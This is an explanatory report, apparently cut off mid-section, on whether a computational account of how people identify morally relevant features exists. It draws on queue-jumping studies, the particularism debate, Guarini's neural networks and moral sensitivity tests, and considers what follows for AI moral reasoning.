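# How people identify morally relevant features: whether one computational account exists, and what follows for AI

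## What the question asks and what would answer it

When people judge what ought to be done in a situation, they rely on a few facts about it and ignore the rest. The facts that matter to the judgment are the situation's *morally relevant features*. Moral psychologists study how people identify these features. The question has lately become relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because a machine that gives moral advice or acts among people has to identify them too. Some researchers want a computational account, which is a description of the process exact enough for a computer to run.

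Take an everyday case. Several people are queuing for the only toilet at a concert venue. Someone at the back is about to throw up, and goes straight to the front. The case comes from a study of queue-jumping by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022), *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, and Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *When to Make Exceptions*, list it among the exceptions that people readily see to the rule against cutting in line. Here are twelve things that might be true of the scene, some from the original wording and some invented:

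- Five people are in the queue.
- The person needs to throw up immediately.
- Everyone who loses a place waits a little longer.
- The person wants the toilet itself, which is what the queue is for.
- The person has not yet waited.
- The person is wearing a green jacket.
- The person's surname begins with M.
- The toilet door opens inwards.
- The interval ends in four minutes.
- There is an empty toilet one floor up.
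- The person is ill from drinking too much.
- Someone near the front has a small child who cannot hold on.

Nearly everyone would count the urgent need and the longer wait as morally relevant. The jacket and the surname are irrelevant. The empty toilet matters only if the sick person knows about it and could get there in time, and the end of the interval matters only because the others want to hear the second half. People would disagree about whether the drinking matters. Even the door could matter if somebody in the queue used a wheelchair. So nobody can tell which facts are relevant by considering each one on its own.

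### Picking out, weighing, deciding

A morally relevant feature is a fact about a case that bears on what ought to be done in it, or helps to explain why. Feature identification means picking those facts out. Logically it comes before weighing, in which a person sets the stranger's need against everyone else's delay, and before the verdict that the stranger may go ahead. (In a real head the stages may well overlap.)

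People can reach the same verdict for different reasons, and they can agree on which features matter without agreeing on how to weigh them. Two people in a queue for a toilet might both let a desperate stranger go first, one out of pity and the other because a mess on the floor would close the toilet to everyone. Two others might agree that only the stranger's need and the delay to the queue matter, but disagree about which matters more. A researcher who records only verdicts will miss that the first two people responded to different features.

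Some work on allocating donor kidneys deliberately separates identifying the relevant features from weighing them. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) describes an approach in which researchers first ask the public which facts about a patient should count, such as urgency, and which should not, such as race. They then have people choose between pairs of patients to estimate how much weight each fact carries. *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment* (Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine, 2024) further distinguishes determining which features matter, such as urgency, from finding their values, such as how urgent a particular person's need is.

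Moral relevance is distinct from moral salience and moral sensitivity. Moral salience is the degree to which a feature captures someone's attention as mattering morally, whether or not it does matter. When a stranger barges past without a word, the rudeness is very salient and may draw attention away from the hand clamped over their mouth. Moral sensitivity is the ability to notice morally relevant features when they are not obvious. A person in the queue shows it by noticing the stranger's pale, sweating face and stepping aside before anyone asks.

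The queue study shows that researchers can learn a lot about people's verdicts without learning how they identify morally relevant features. Awad and colleagues wrote 25 reasons for cutting in line at a deli, a toilet or an airport, and analysed answers from 301 of 407 participants after attention checks. They coded each scenario for two facts: whether the person wants the main thing the queue is for, and whether the person has already waited. A concert-goer about to be sick wants the main thing and has not waited. Someone who merely needs the toilet gets the same codes, so the two codes don't distinguish an emergency from ordinary queue-jumping.

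Figures from Jin and colleagues, who reuse the scenarios, show the gap. Of 86 respondents, 88 percent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar order without waiting, while 5 percent of 86 would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours skip the line. Both people want the main service and neither has waited. The obvious difference is need, which the queue study measured indirectly by asking how much better or worse off the line-cutter would be. But the researchers chose that question themselves, so they tested how verdicts follow from features they had already selected.

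One result in the study may be evidence that people identify the morally relevant features themselves. Half the participants answered the questions about who gains and who loses before giving their verdicts, and half answered them afterwards. The order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 scenarios. Awad and colleagues conjecture that people had already gone through the evaluation in their heads. Another explanation fits equally well. Each vignette is only a sentence or two long and contains hardly anything except the relevant facts, so participants would have noticed those facts without the questions.

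### What makes an account computational

David Marr, who studied vision, held that we have to explain an information-processing device at three levels. The first is the problem it solves and why that is the right problem. The second is the procedure it follows and how it represents inputs and outputs. The third is the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

He illustrated this with a cash register. The problem it solves is addition, and shoppers' expectations explain why it adds prices rather than multiplying them. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The total should stay the same if the goods are reordered or split into two piles. Returning an item should cancel its price. Only addition meets all these conditions. The procedure might be to add the digits from the right and carry, and the physical realisation might be cogs or transistors.

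Feature identification takes a situation as input and returns the facts about it that bear on what ought to be done. Saying what makes one set of facts the right output is much harder than it was for the till. *Computational ethics*, by Awad and colleagues, stresses one condition that might help, consistency, which requires similar decisions in cases with the same relevant characteristics. But a person can check two cases for consistency only after deciding which of their characteristics are relevant, so the condition assumes the answer it would have to provide.

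Rival theories would mostly differ about the procedure. Someone in the toilet queue might compare the scene with remembered cases, run down a mental checklist, or imagine what each person present could complain about. All three procedures could produce the same list of relevant features. The physical level, neurons or chips, matters least here because the question is what process people follow.

*Computational ethics* takes Marr's work on vision as its model, mainly for his emphasis on stating exactly how an input becomes an output. The paper criticizes many theories of moral decision-making for being stated only in words and predicting only that people will choose one option more often in some circumstances than in others. From here on, an account counts as computational if it states a mental capacity's input, output and procedure precisely enough to be run. "People notice what their upbringing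 has taught them to notice" may be true, but it doesn't meet this definition, because nobody could run it on the concert queue and get a list of the features they would notice.

### The claim that no unified account exists

In the August 2026 position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues write that "there is no unified computational account of how humans identify morally relevant features". The paper discusses how researchers test the moral reasoning of large language models (the systems behind chatbots). The missing account concerns them because a system has to determine which aspects of a situation are relevant before it can apply any norm, and current evaluations cover only the features their designers anticipated.

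The claim takes up one sentence, which gives no argument for it and credits it to unnamed "prior work". None of the other works discussed in this section contains an earlier statement of it. *Computational ethics* comes closest, listing as an outstanding question how to develop a model that precisely captures human moral judgment, but that question is broader. So the claim is better treated as a hypothesis to check against the candidate theories than as an established finding.

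The claim that there is no unified account could also mean either that nobody has yet produced one or, far more boldly, that none is possible, perhaps because people have no single capacity for an account to describe. Kierans and colleagues assert only that none exists, and they seem fairly hopeful about progress. They point out that many moral theories specify which aspects of a situation count, so better formal representations of those theories should also help with identifying morally relevant features.

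Two years earlier, Kwon and colleagues had acknowledged more specifically that theory-driven models are lacking for most morally charged cases. By a theory-driven model, they mean a formula or program that is derived from a psychological theory and predicts moral judgments from features the theory identifies. Their admission carries some weight because two of the three authors, Levine and Tenenbaum, also worked on the queue study and helped build its model.

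The existing models share very little. One covers cases in which a stranger offers a man named Hank money to damage his neighbour's property. Its two inputs are the size of the offer and the cost of undoing the damage, neither of which exists in the toilet-queue cases. A third set of cases, about a summer camp that bans cannonballing into its pool, had no theory-driven model.

A complete set of models would not settle the matter either. Kwon and colleagues write that how to select the right model automatically for a given case "remains an open question". Selecting a model also requires identifying features, only at a more general level. Before applying the queue model to the concert case, someone must recognize that the case is about queuing, and not mainly about hygiene or what people owe a stranger who is ill.

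### Four requirements

None of these papers spells out what a unified account would have to do. The four requirements below are therefore this report's own test, and they are only as sound as the reasons given for them.

1. The account starts from an undigested description. The line-cutting vignettes that Jin and colleagues use average about sixty words, and whoever wrote them had no reason to put in a green jacket. A *pre-packaged case* is a test case like this, whose wording and selection of details already show the reader which features matter. Existing symbolic models need still more preparation, since, as Kwon and colleagues note, they cannot take in ordinary language and rely on formal specifications of the problem. A theory that works only on such inputs begins after the hard part is over.

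2. It covers unlike kinds of case. Jin and colleagues have 148 vignettes but only three rules, on queues, property and the pool, and they say themselves that these are a small subset of the rules that guide people. A unified account would also have to handle a lie to a friend and the allocation of a kidney. It need not do so by a single mechanism. If people use several, the account has to say which one operates when.

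3. It explains why a feature counts in one case and not in another. One of the pool vignettes has a girl so small that she never makes a loud sound when she cannonballs, though she still makes a big splash. The camp had made its rule to keep water off the children's art, and 32 percent of 60 respondents said that she could jump. Had the camp made the rule because of noise, her quietness would have been the best argument in her favour. A table recording that quietness counts under one rule and not under the other would be accurate, and would explain nothing.

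4. It predicts what people pick out, errors included. The question is how people identify relevant features, and people overlook things and fasten on the wrong ones. They also misjudge the features they do find: they often overestimate what it would cost to repair damage to a house, as Kwon and colleagues found. "People" needs some care as well. Jin and colleagues limit their conclusions to residents of the United States, where all their respondents live.

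A theory can satisfy some of these and fail others, because they test different things. The moral theory that only well-being matters applies to both queues and kidneys, and it explains why the end of the interval is relevant if, and only if, somebody would miss the second half. But it poorly predicts what people notice. Awad and colleagues observe that a deli customer can usually skip the line for a glass of tap water but probably not for a soda, even when both would delay the line equally.

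Their own model of queue-jumping has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They built it to capture the graded judgments of actual people, but it covers only queues, and the researchers supplied its variables.

Another example is universalization, the test of asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same. *Computational ethics* presents it as a procedure: count the people who would want to do the act and are in a position to, estimate the consequences if they all did, and convert the result into a degree of acceptability. This is clearly computational, but it doesn't work from an undigested description, because somebody has to decide beforehand what counts as "the same" act. If the act is "skipping the queue", everyone at the concert might want to do it. If it is "skipping the queue when about to be sick", hardly anyone will on a given night, and the answer changes.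 Choosing between those descriptions means deciding whether the sickness is relevant.

Failing some of these requirements is more serious than failing others. A theory that handles only queues may still correctly describe part of the capacity, and researchers can extend it or combine it with others. But if researchers have to supply the morally relevant features themselves, the theory does not describe how people find them, however well it predicts people's verdicts.

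## Whether a feature can matter in one case and not in another

The simplest way to identify morally relevant features would be to check every case against a list. The philosopher W. D. Ross published a list of seven in *The Right and the Good* (1930): keeping promises, making amends, showing gratitude, doing justice, helping others, improving oneself and not harming anyone. He called these *prima facie duties*, meaning that each always counts, although another may outweigh it. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch and come across a car accident on the way. You should stay and help, but the promise still counts, so you owe your friend an apology.

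On this view, a feature's relevance never changes, and only its importance varies from case to case. Ross was much less confident about verdicts. *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (Ridge and McKeever, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2016) reports that he saw no use in exceptionless principles about what people ought to do all things considered. But identifying the relevant features, as opposed to weighing them, would take only seven questions.

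Jonathan Dancy, the philosopher who has done most to attack this picture, thinks that relevance itself varies. In one of his examples, you have borrowed a book from a friend, which is ordinarily a reason to return it to him, but then you learn that he had stolen it from the library. Ross's approach suggests that you still have some reason to return it to your friend, but that the library's claim outweighs it. Dancy thinks you no longer have that reason at all. Levine retells the case in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism* and adds one in which a good feature turns bad. Willingly telling a Gestapo agent the truth, even about the time of day, would be regrettable.

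The general view behind these examples, *holism about reasons*, is that a feature which is a reason for an act in one case may be no reason, or a reason against it, in another. Dancy is also a *particularist*, which means he denies that morality depends on principles. His opponents are called *generalists*.

### What switches a reason on or off

If a feature can count in one case and not in another, something else about the two cases must explain the difference. Dancy and others have named the roles that facts can play. Most of the examples below come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and concern whether to make a remark at a gathering.

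- A *favourer* is the reason itself: the remark is funny.
- An *enabler* lets the favourer count without being a reason of its own: the audience will appreciate the joke.
- A *defeater*, or disabler, stops the favourer from counting at all: the remark is also offensive.
- An *intensifier* makes the favourer count for more: the mood is unduly sombre, and a joke would break it.
- An *attenuator* makes the favourer count for less: half the audience has heard the joke before.

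The same fact can count differently in different cases. Guarini (2013), in *Moral Case Classification and the Nonlocality of Reasons*, gives the example of planning. Planning makes a killing worse when bank robbers work out in detail how to kill tellers who offer no resistance. But it may make killing less bad when a country under attack plans how to fight within the laws of war, because the planning keeps the killing from getting out of hand. Guarini concedes that not everyone will share these intuitions.

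Some philosophers think the distinctions are unnecessary. They would include the enablers and defeaters in the reason itself, so that your reason for returning the book is that you borrowed it from someone who owned it, who wants it back, and so on. This larger reason might count the same way every time it occurs. But it would hardly ever occur twice, and it is doubtful whether people act on reasons this detailed.

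This dispute matters less for identifying features than one might expect. The theft is morally relevant whether it is part of the reason or a condition on it, and someone who overlooks the theft will give the book to the wrong person. The empty toilet one floor up from the concert queue is also relevant, because it can weaken the case for letting the sick person go first, even though it is no reason by itself to do anything.

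### From holism to the impossibility of a program

Holism might seem to rule out any computational account of feature identification. Set out line by line, the argument runs as follows:

1. Any feature that is a reason in one case could be no reason, or the opposite reason, in another.
2. A moral principle gives a feature the same significance wherever it occurs.
3. So there are no true moral principles.
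4. A program that identified morally relevant features would have to follow true moral principles.
5. So no such program is possible, and neither is a computational account of how people identify these features.

Particularists have argued for the first three lines, though Dancy is sometimes more careful. He suggests in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Particularism*, that the strongest defensible version allows some moral principles and denies only that sound moral thinking depends on them. He compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person would not need. The last two lines go further, but it is easy to move from the first three to these without noticing. Chappell (2005), in a review of Dancy's *Ethics without Principles*, complains about common rhetoric that presents particularism as the view that people should not reach moral decisions "mechanically"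 or "algorithmically".

Holism may not be true, and Guarini has an argument for being cautious about the examples used to support it. A large man gets stuck in the only exit of a cave, with many people trapped behind him. In one version they can save themselves only by killing him. In another they have to wound him gravely, and in a third they need only ask him to exert himself a little. Many people think that even the killing would be permissible. The natural explanation, which Ross would have given, is that the fact that it is a killing still counts against the act, but the lives saved outweigh it. If the lives at stake instead removed the reason against killing him, nothing would count against it, just as nothing counts against asking him to push, and those two cases should seem morally alike. But killing him seems much closer to wounding him than to asking him to push.

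The stolen book example passes this test. If you return the book to the library, you seem to owe the thief nothing, and the thief seems to have no claim for the library's to outweigh. So at least some features that matter in one case don't matter in another.

Holism requires more than that, because it is a claim about every reason. In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory* (2002), Cullity defends what he calls weak particularism, the view that some features vary in this way and others always count in the same direction. If he is right, a few entries on a list like Ross's could count in the same direction in every case.

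Holism is also a claim about what is possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that holism would still be true if a feature counted the same way in every actual case, as long as it *could* count differently. This makes holism hard to refute, but also less of a problem for psychologists. If cruelty counts against an act in every case people meet, a model of how they judge can treat its effect as fixed without losing accuracy.

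### Why principles can survive holism

The argument's weakest claim is that a principle must give a feature the same significance everywhere. Ordinary principles are more flexible. Väyrynen notes in *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism* that people brought up to think they should not hurt others also recognize exceptions, such as self-defence. McKeever and Ridge argue against Dancy that even if features count only under certain conditions, it may be possible to write those conditions into the principle. For example, "Return what you borrow to the lender, unless the lender stole it" is a principle in which borrowing does not always have the same significance.

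They find the same structure in Kant, though he is not a particularist. On their reading, the fact that an act would make someone happy counts in its favour if the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with Kant's supreme principle, the categorical imperative, and has no weight otherwise.

A small extension of Dancy's own example shows that a computer can handle features with no constant effect. Suppose either Ann or Ben lent you a book. Sometimes the lender owns the book, and sometimes the lender stole it from the other.

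| Who lent you the book? | Did the lender steal it from the other? | Who should get it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | No | Ann |
| Ann | Yes | Ben |
| Ben | No | Ben |
| Ben | Yes | Ann |

If Ann lent you the book, that favours giving it to her, unless she stole it from Ben, in which case it favours giving it to him. Likewise, a theft by the lender counts for Ann if Ben was the lender and against her if she was. One line of code can still cover all four cases. Let *a* be 1 if Ann lent the book and 0 if Ben did, and let *s* be 1 if the lender stole it and 0 if not. Then *a* + *s* − 2*as* is 1 when Ann should get the book and 0 when Ben should. Changing the lender from Ben to Ann changes the result by 1 − 2*s*, which is +1 without a theft and −1 with one. So the function is easy to compute even though neither feature has a constant effect.

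A generalist may object that the table leaves out ownership, the feature that matters. The owner does get the book in all four rows, which shows that a feature can look erratic merely because someone has described the case at the wrong level. A particularist can answer that the importance of ownership varies too, since you shouldn't return a borrowed kitchen knife to its owner in the middle of a fight. Ross and Dancy would disagree about whether this process ever reaches features that always count, but the program can proceed without settling that question.

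The same is true of longer lists. For any finite number of yes-or-no features, somebody could in principle write out every combination with the right answer next to it. The twelve facts about the concert queue would need 4,096 rows, and thirty features would need more than a billion. Such a table would be a very poor explanation, but a computer could look up the answers in it. So holism cannot make the right answers uncomputable as long as the list of features is finite.

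Dancy replies to McKeever and Ridge that if holism is true, any principles that happened to hold would be "cosmic accidents", and looking for them would be an odd way to do moral philosophy. They answer that whether the principles would be accidents depends on what moral properties are. Suppose that being good *is* being a pleasure without malice. Then pleasure counts in some cases and not in others, as holism allows, and the principle describing this is not an accident. Even if Dancy were right about moral philosophy, someone modelling human judgment could still use an accidental regularity.

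### Whether learners need a pattern

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argue against particularism from the fact that nobody learns right from wrong by memorizing billions of rows in a table. In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), they describe someone who judges an act wrong on learning that it broke a promise. The person judges it right on learning that breaking the promise saved a life, then wrong again on learning that many more people died as a result. Each new fact changes the judgment and is stated without moral words.

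*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) sets out the three philosophers' view of such cases. People learn a word like "wrong" from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new acts. If wrong acts had nothing in common apart from being wrong, this ability would be a mystery. They conclude that there must be a pattern in the non-moral facts, and that learners must have picked it up. The pattern may be extremely complicated, and it may be a set of alternatives, so that every wrong act has at least one of several features.

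Jackson, Pettit and Smith also point to how people argue. Those who defend abortion have to explain why they oppose infanticide, and those who reject contraception as unnatural have to explain why they accept glasses. These challenges make sense only if moral words apply to things because of what they are like. If the acts that people call wrong had no common pattern, they say, it would be incredible that people apply the word so consistently.

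John McDowell's work contains a reply to them, although he did not write it as one. He held that moral concepts may be *shapeless* in non-moral terms. Someone could list all the acts a moral word applies to, describe them without moral words, and find nothing in the descriptions that groups just those acts together. On his view, competent speakers share a way of life. They find the same things outrageous or funny and recognize the same remarks as rebukes, and this lets them apply a word to new cases in the same way.

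Tsu gives an example from China, where people would recognize filial piety in an elderly man who puts on colourful clothes and dances for his aged parents. An outsider could watch several such performances, spot everything they have in common, and still not know why people there call them filial piety.

The reply is limited because McDowell claims only that there need not be a pattern in the non-moral facts, so there could still be one. Tsu stresses this limit and uses the reply only to argue that Jackson, Pettit and Smith haven't proved that a pattern must exist. Dancy denies that shapelessness is the right way to understand his particularism.

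Tsu has other replies, and three of them concern how people learn concepts:

- Jay Garfield argued that a pattern has to be fairly short and clear if creatures with limited minds are to learn it. But hardly anyone has even tried to state one for an ordinary concept such as "game", let alone for "wrong".
- The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people are quicker to identify robins as birds than penguins. This suggests that they compare things with typical examples and don't check for something that all birds share.
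- John Horty analysed reasoning with *defaults*, which are generalizations that allow exceptions. Told that Tweety is a bird, people infer that Tweety flies, and they withdraw the inference on learning that Tweety is a penguin.

These are good replies to the claim that all wrong acts must have something in common. But they don't support the claim that a computational account is impossible, because researchers can program both comparison with typical examples and reasoning with defaults. In both cases, the learner takes something finite from the examples and applies it to new ones, even though there is no single feature that all the instances share.

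McDowell's view would be harder to turn into a program. If what cruel acts have in common lies partly in how people respond to them, a program that analyzes only the acts will miss it. The program would have to model the people as well. McDowell gives a reason to expect this to be difficult, but does not prove it impossible.

### What Guarini's networks learned

When Jackson, Pettit and Smith challenged particularists to explain how anyone learns right from wrong, Dancy, the best-known particularist, answered that artificial neural networks might show how to do it without principles. A neural network is a program made of simple connected units. During training, it adjusts the strengths of the connections until its outputs match the examples, and nobody gives it a moral rule such as "killing is wrong". Dancy would therefore presumably reject the claim that a program has to follow moral principles.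 Paul Churchland later made a proposal similar to Dancy's in *Rules* (2015), partly because it is so hard to write down rules that would turn someone into a skilled pianist or chess player.

Guarini tested the suggestion. He had already raised doubts about it in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010), and his 2013 paper describes in detail a tiny network of 57 units. In every case, one of two people, Jack or Jill, kills the other or allows the other to die. The descriptions also draw on six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini turned each phrase into a string of numbers and fed the phrases in one at a time, while the network kept a record of what had come before. It was supposed to output 1 for a permissible act and −1 for an impermissible one.

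He trained it on 59 cases and tested it on 267 others. During training, he had the network classify each case as the phrases came in, and gave it the correct answer along the way instead of waiting until the end of the description. This helped a great deal, since some of his earlier networks never learned from verdicts on whole cases alone.

The most interesting cases come from the abortion debate. In a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake up to find that kidnappers have connected you to a violinist who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Guarini represents unplugging yourself as letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, and abortion after rape as killing someone to escape one. The network classified all 37 cases of letting die to escape a burden as permissible and all 37 cases of killing to escape one as impermissible. The training set had included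 only four of each.

Guarini then looked at how the network represented the cases internally. Its 24 middle units place each case at a point in a 24-dimensional space, so he could measure how close the cases were to one another. The permissible and impermissible cases lay on opposite sides along the direction in which the cases differed most. Killing and revenge generally moved a case towards the impermissible side, while self-defence and escape from a burden moved it towards the permissible side. The network learned these resemblances while learning the verdicts, without being given any information about which cases were alike.

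One case of killing to escape a burden lay closer to the permissible cases than to the impermissible ones, even though the network ultimately classified it as impermissible. The network also classified plain killing, with no motive or consequence, as impermissible, although it had never trained on such a case. When Guarini replaced the killing with a meaningless filler and kept the escape from a burden, the network answered "permissible". He infers that killing moves a case toward "impermissible" and escaping a burden moves it toward "permissible" throughout the network, and that only the strength of each effect changes between the middle units and the output. He argues that if killing to escape a burden counted only as an indivisible whole, it would be hard to explain why such cases end up near the permissible ones.

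So a program can extend moral verdicts to new cases without being given a moral principle, which supports Dancy's suggestion. But this network seems to have learned something like principles, with each feature consistently shifting the verdict one way, and that is closer to Ross's view than to Dancy's.

It is unclear how much this shows about people, because Guarini chose the features himself. He acknowledges that he gave the network the ones he expected it to use. It had no irrelevant features to ignore, such as a green jacket, so it learned how relevant features bear on a verdict but did not learn how to find them. He adds that it would detect nothing in common between a rape and an enslavement, although both violate a person's autonomy, because the two descriptions share no phrase.

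The features' consistent influence may also reflect the training cases. If the verdicts Guarini supplied happen to fit a scheme in which killing always counts against an act, a network that learns them well will tend to reproduce that scheme, whether or not it is correct. He also does not give an overall score for the 267 test cases. His result about closeness depends on a measure of distance that he chose without evidence that people judge similarity the same way.

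Guarini's modest conclusion may be the most useful idea in the paper. He raises the possibility, without claiming it is true, that moral features have strong general tendencies but the conditions under which each one counts are not *surveyable*, meaning that a list of them would be too long for a person to use as a premise in reasoning. A generalist could then point to the tendencies, while a particularist could point out that nobody can write down all the conditions. A computational account would still be possible, because a network can store the conditions even if nobody can list them.

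### What it would take to rule out a program

Holism rules out a computational account only when combined with two further premises. One is that no finite rule specifies which features count in which cases. Some particularists hold a similar view about verdicts, which Selim Berker calls *noncombinatorialism*. On this view, there is no finite way to state how the reasons in a case combine to make an act right or wrong. If this view were true, no program could give the right verdict in every possible case, because a program is a finite text.

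But holism doesn't imply it, as the table of Ann and Ben shows, and Berker argues that the two views are hard to combine. To call something a reason is to say that it counts in favour of an act. He thinks that if nobody can say anything general about how reasons lead to verdicts, "counting in favour" becomes an empty metaphor.

The other premise is that people reliably pick out the right features across an unlimited variety of cases, and there is little reason to believe that they do. The argument needs this premise because a computational account of human judgment only has to pick out the features people pick out, including their mistakes. Such an account could exist even if morality is too irregular for any finite rule and no program always picks out the right features. Some particularists describe moral wisdom as a skill that covers a wide range of cases and can fail in completely new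 ones, which is also how we would expect a finite procedure to behave. Dancy once called the virtuous person's gift a "contentless ability" to see what matters when it matters, but leaving the ability undescribed doesn't show that it can't be described.

Even the modest version of holism, if true, rules out a checklist that takes features one at a time and gives each the same significance in every case. A psychological theory that lists the relevant features in advance therefore has to specify when each one counts, and it can't do that by adding more features. Richard Holton reads the moral principle "lying is wrong" as "if an act is a lie, *and that's it*, then it is wrong", where "that's it" means that no other principle, given the facts, overrides this one. The difficulty is that a person who relies on such a principle has to know that nothing else about the case makes a difference, apparently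 without checking everything else about it.

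## How people notice what matters

A person can accept every sound moral principle and still fail to act on one because they didn't notice the fact that made it apply. Lawrence Blum, in *Moral Perception and Particularity* (1994), describes two passengers, John and Joan, sitting in a subway car with no free seats. A woman in her thirties is standing nearby with two rather full shopping bags. John sees that she is standing and has bags, but only Joan sees that she is uncomfortable.

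John may agree that people should help a stranger who is struggling, and he might stand up at once if Joan nudged him. But the woman's discomfort does not stand out to him. Missing it once might only mean he was distracted, but Blum thinks that regularly missing other people's discomfort is a moral shortcoming in itself, separate from any mistake about what to do.

The philosopher Barbara Herman gives an example of the opposite error. Late at night, a warm-hearted person sees someone struggling with a heavy load at the back door of an art museum, and wants to help. The helper focuses on the struggle, but it is no reason to help if the load is a stolen painting. The facts that matter are the late hour and the back door, which the helper saw but drew no conclusion from.

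People sometimes notice morally irrelevant features and miss relevant ones, so a correct theory of what matters would not predict what they notice, and a complete record of what they notice would not show what matters.

Blum also doubts that noticing is a single ability. In another of his cases, a taxi drives past a black woman and her child and stops for Tim, a white man who is also waiting. Tim gets in, relieved, without registering that the driver may have passed over the woman and child because of their race. Someone who would notice the discomfort on the subway could easily miss this, and vice versa. If Blum is right, a unified account would have to describe several abilities.

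Philosophers disagree about what people like Joan perceive. Some think that people literally see moral properties, such as an act's cruelty. Vance and Werner defend the more modest idea that attention tends to go to morally relevant features. As Toribio (2024) explains it, perception can direct attention to these features without representing them as moral. Joan's attention can go to the woman's strained grip on the bags without her seeing a duty. The modest idea is easier to test because psychologists can measure attention, but it doesn't explain why Joan's attention goes to the grip and John's doesn't.

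### Herman's rules of moral salience

Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on a *maxim* that they could will everyone to follow. A maxim states what someone is doing, in what circumstances and for what purpose. Suppose John's maxim is "When I have a seat and want to rest, I keep it". Everyone could follow that without trouble, so it passes the test. John would find it harder to will that everyone follow "I keep my seat even when someone beside me is struggling to stand", because one day he may be the person struggling. But the test doesn't specify which maxim to examine, and John will never think of the second one unless he notices the person struggling beside him.

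The universalization test had the same difficulty with the concert queue, where its result depended on whether the description of the act mentioned the sickness. Vaccarino Bremner treats moral salience as a problem for Kantian ethics in general, because people often think of the categorical imperative as a test.

Herman's solution, in *The Practice of Moral Judgment* (1993), is that people bring *rules of moral salience* to the test. These rules pick out the features of a situation or planned act that call for moral attention. For example, a rule might pick out the fact that an act would deceive somebody, so the person would include the deception in the maxim they test. They would still need the categorical imperative to determine whether the deception is wrong and how much it weighs.

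Herman argues that without such rules, someone could understand the categorical imperative perfectly and still not know when to use it or what maxim to test with it. The rules also help explain why people don't stop to test maxims about trivial choices, such as which shoe to put on first.

People acquire these rules in childhood, as part of their moral education. Herman thinks the rules shape how people see a situation, and that people don't learn them as a list of facts or consult them like a manual. A parent who tells a child "Look at her face, you've upset her" is teaching the child where to look as well as what to do. Metapsychology's review of Herman's later book *Moral Literacy* describes the mature capacity as a set of connected intellectual, emotional and motivational dispositions, not just a set of rules.

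Upbringing can also teach bad rules. Children who grow up where certain people are treated as if they hardly matter may learn not to notice when those people suffer. Herman thinks we can criticize such rules, because the purpose of having rules is to recognize where respect for persons should affect what we do. So her account, unlike many moral theories, covers errors. It predicts that people's blind spots will follow their upbringing, but not which ones a given upbringing will produce.

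These rules are hard to write down and program, although the word "rules" suggests that somebody could. John may already have the rule "Pay attention to other people's discomfort", but it doesn't help him, because it only applies once he has noticed that the woman is uncomfortable. We could give him a rule with a more visible trigger, such as "Pay attention to people standing with full bags". But then he would need others for people who keep shifting their weight or have just come off a night shift, and many people who fit these descriptions are comfortable. Similarly, a rule that flags deception would also flag surprise parties and poker, where deceiving people is usually acceptable.

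In *Is Moral Perception Essentially Rule-Governed?*, Tsu (2020) argues that Herman's rules are neither sufficient nor necessary for moral perception. He replaces them with a sensitivity that people acquire by sharing a way of life, an idea he takes from McDowell. Tsu seems right that a short written list would not be enough. But this doesn't prove there is no procedure, since Guarini's network also sorted new cases without a written list. Herman's rules are best understood as describing what a good upbringing has to achieve. They don't explain how someone who sees a subway car notices the fact that matters in it.

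### How psychologists score moral sensitivity

In the 1980s the psychologist James Rest divided moral behaviour into four components. Each can fail separately, as Blum's subway car illustrates:

- *Moral sensitivity* is interpreting the situation, including who is affected and how. John fails here.
- *Moral judgment* is working out what one ought to do. A passenger might see the woman's discomfort and wrongly conclude that it is none of his business.
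- *Moral motivation* is putting that conclusion ahead of other things one wants. A passenger might know that he should stand up and prefer to sit.
- *Moral character* is having the persistence and skill to carry it out. A passenger might mean to offer his seat and be too shy to speak.

Sensitivity comes first logically, but Rest did not think people always go through the components in order. For example, someone who has already decided to stay seated may avoid looking at the woman.

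In 1985, Muriel Bebeau, Rest and a colleague built the Dental Ethical Sensitivity Test for dental students. Students listen to recorded conversations between a dentist and a patient or colleague, then respond as if they were the dentist and explain their thinking. Nobody tells them what the ethical problem is. Trained raters check each transcript against a list of points and score how well the student noticed the patient's circumstances and recognized a dentist's responsibilities. Suppose a patient asks for the cheapest filling and mentions in passing that her husband must not see the bill. A student who talks only about fillings would get a low score. Other researchers have made similar tests for other professions, including one that uses videos of racial intolerance in schools.

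These tests come closer than most to describing a situation without pointing out the moral issue, because the student has to find it in a conversation that is mostly about teeth. They also let researchers ask whether people who are good at moral judgment are good at noticing moral issues. Researchers usually measure judgment with Rest's Defining Issues Test, which presents a dilemma with twelve considerations and asks people to rate and rank them by importance.

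The two abilities are only loosely related. Early studies of dental students found weak to moderate positive correlations between the two tests, and You and Bebeau (2013), who compared measures of all four components in dental students, found low correlations among them. Some of this looseness may come from the tests themselves, because imprecise scores make any correlation look weaker and talking through a case is a different task from ranking items on a page. But the Defining Issues Test also gives people the considerations that they have to find for themselves in the dental test, so skill at one is unlikely to guarantee skill at the other.

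Experts listed beforehand the points a good dentist would notice, so a sensitivity score measures how far a student agrees with the experts. It doesn't record how the student found the points, and a student who noticed something important that the experts had missed might get no credit for it.

### Whether moral words stand out

If upbringing shapes how a situation looks, its effects might appear before people have had time to reason. In *The moral pop-out effect*, Gantman and Van Bavel (2014) looked for such effects in reading. They flashed strings of letters on a screen and asked people whether each one was a word. Some of the words concerned morality, and the rest were unrelated to it but similar in length and frequency. In three experiments, people recognized the moral words more often, but only when the words were flashed so briefly that they were barely visible.

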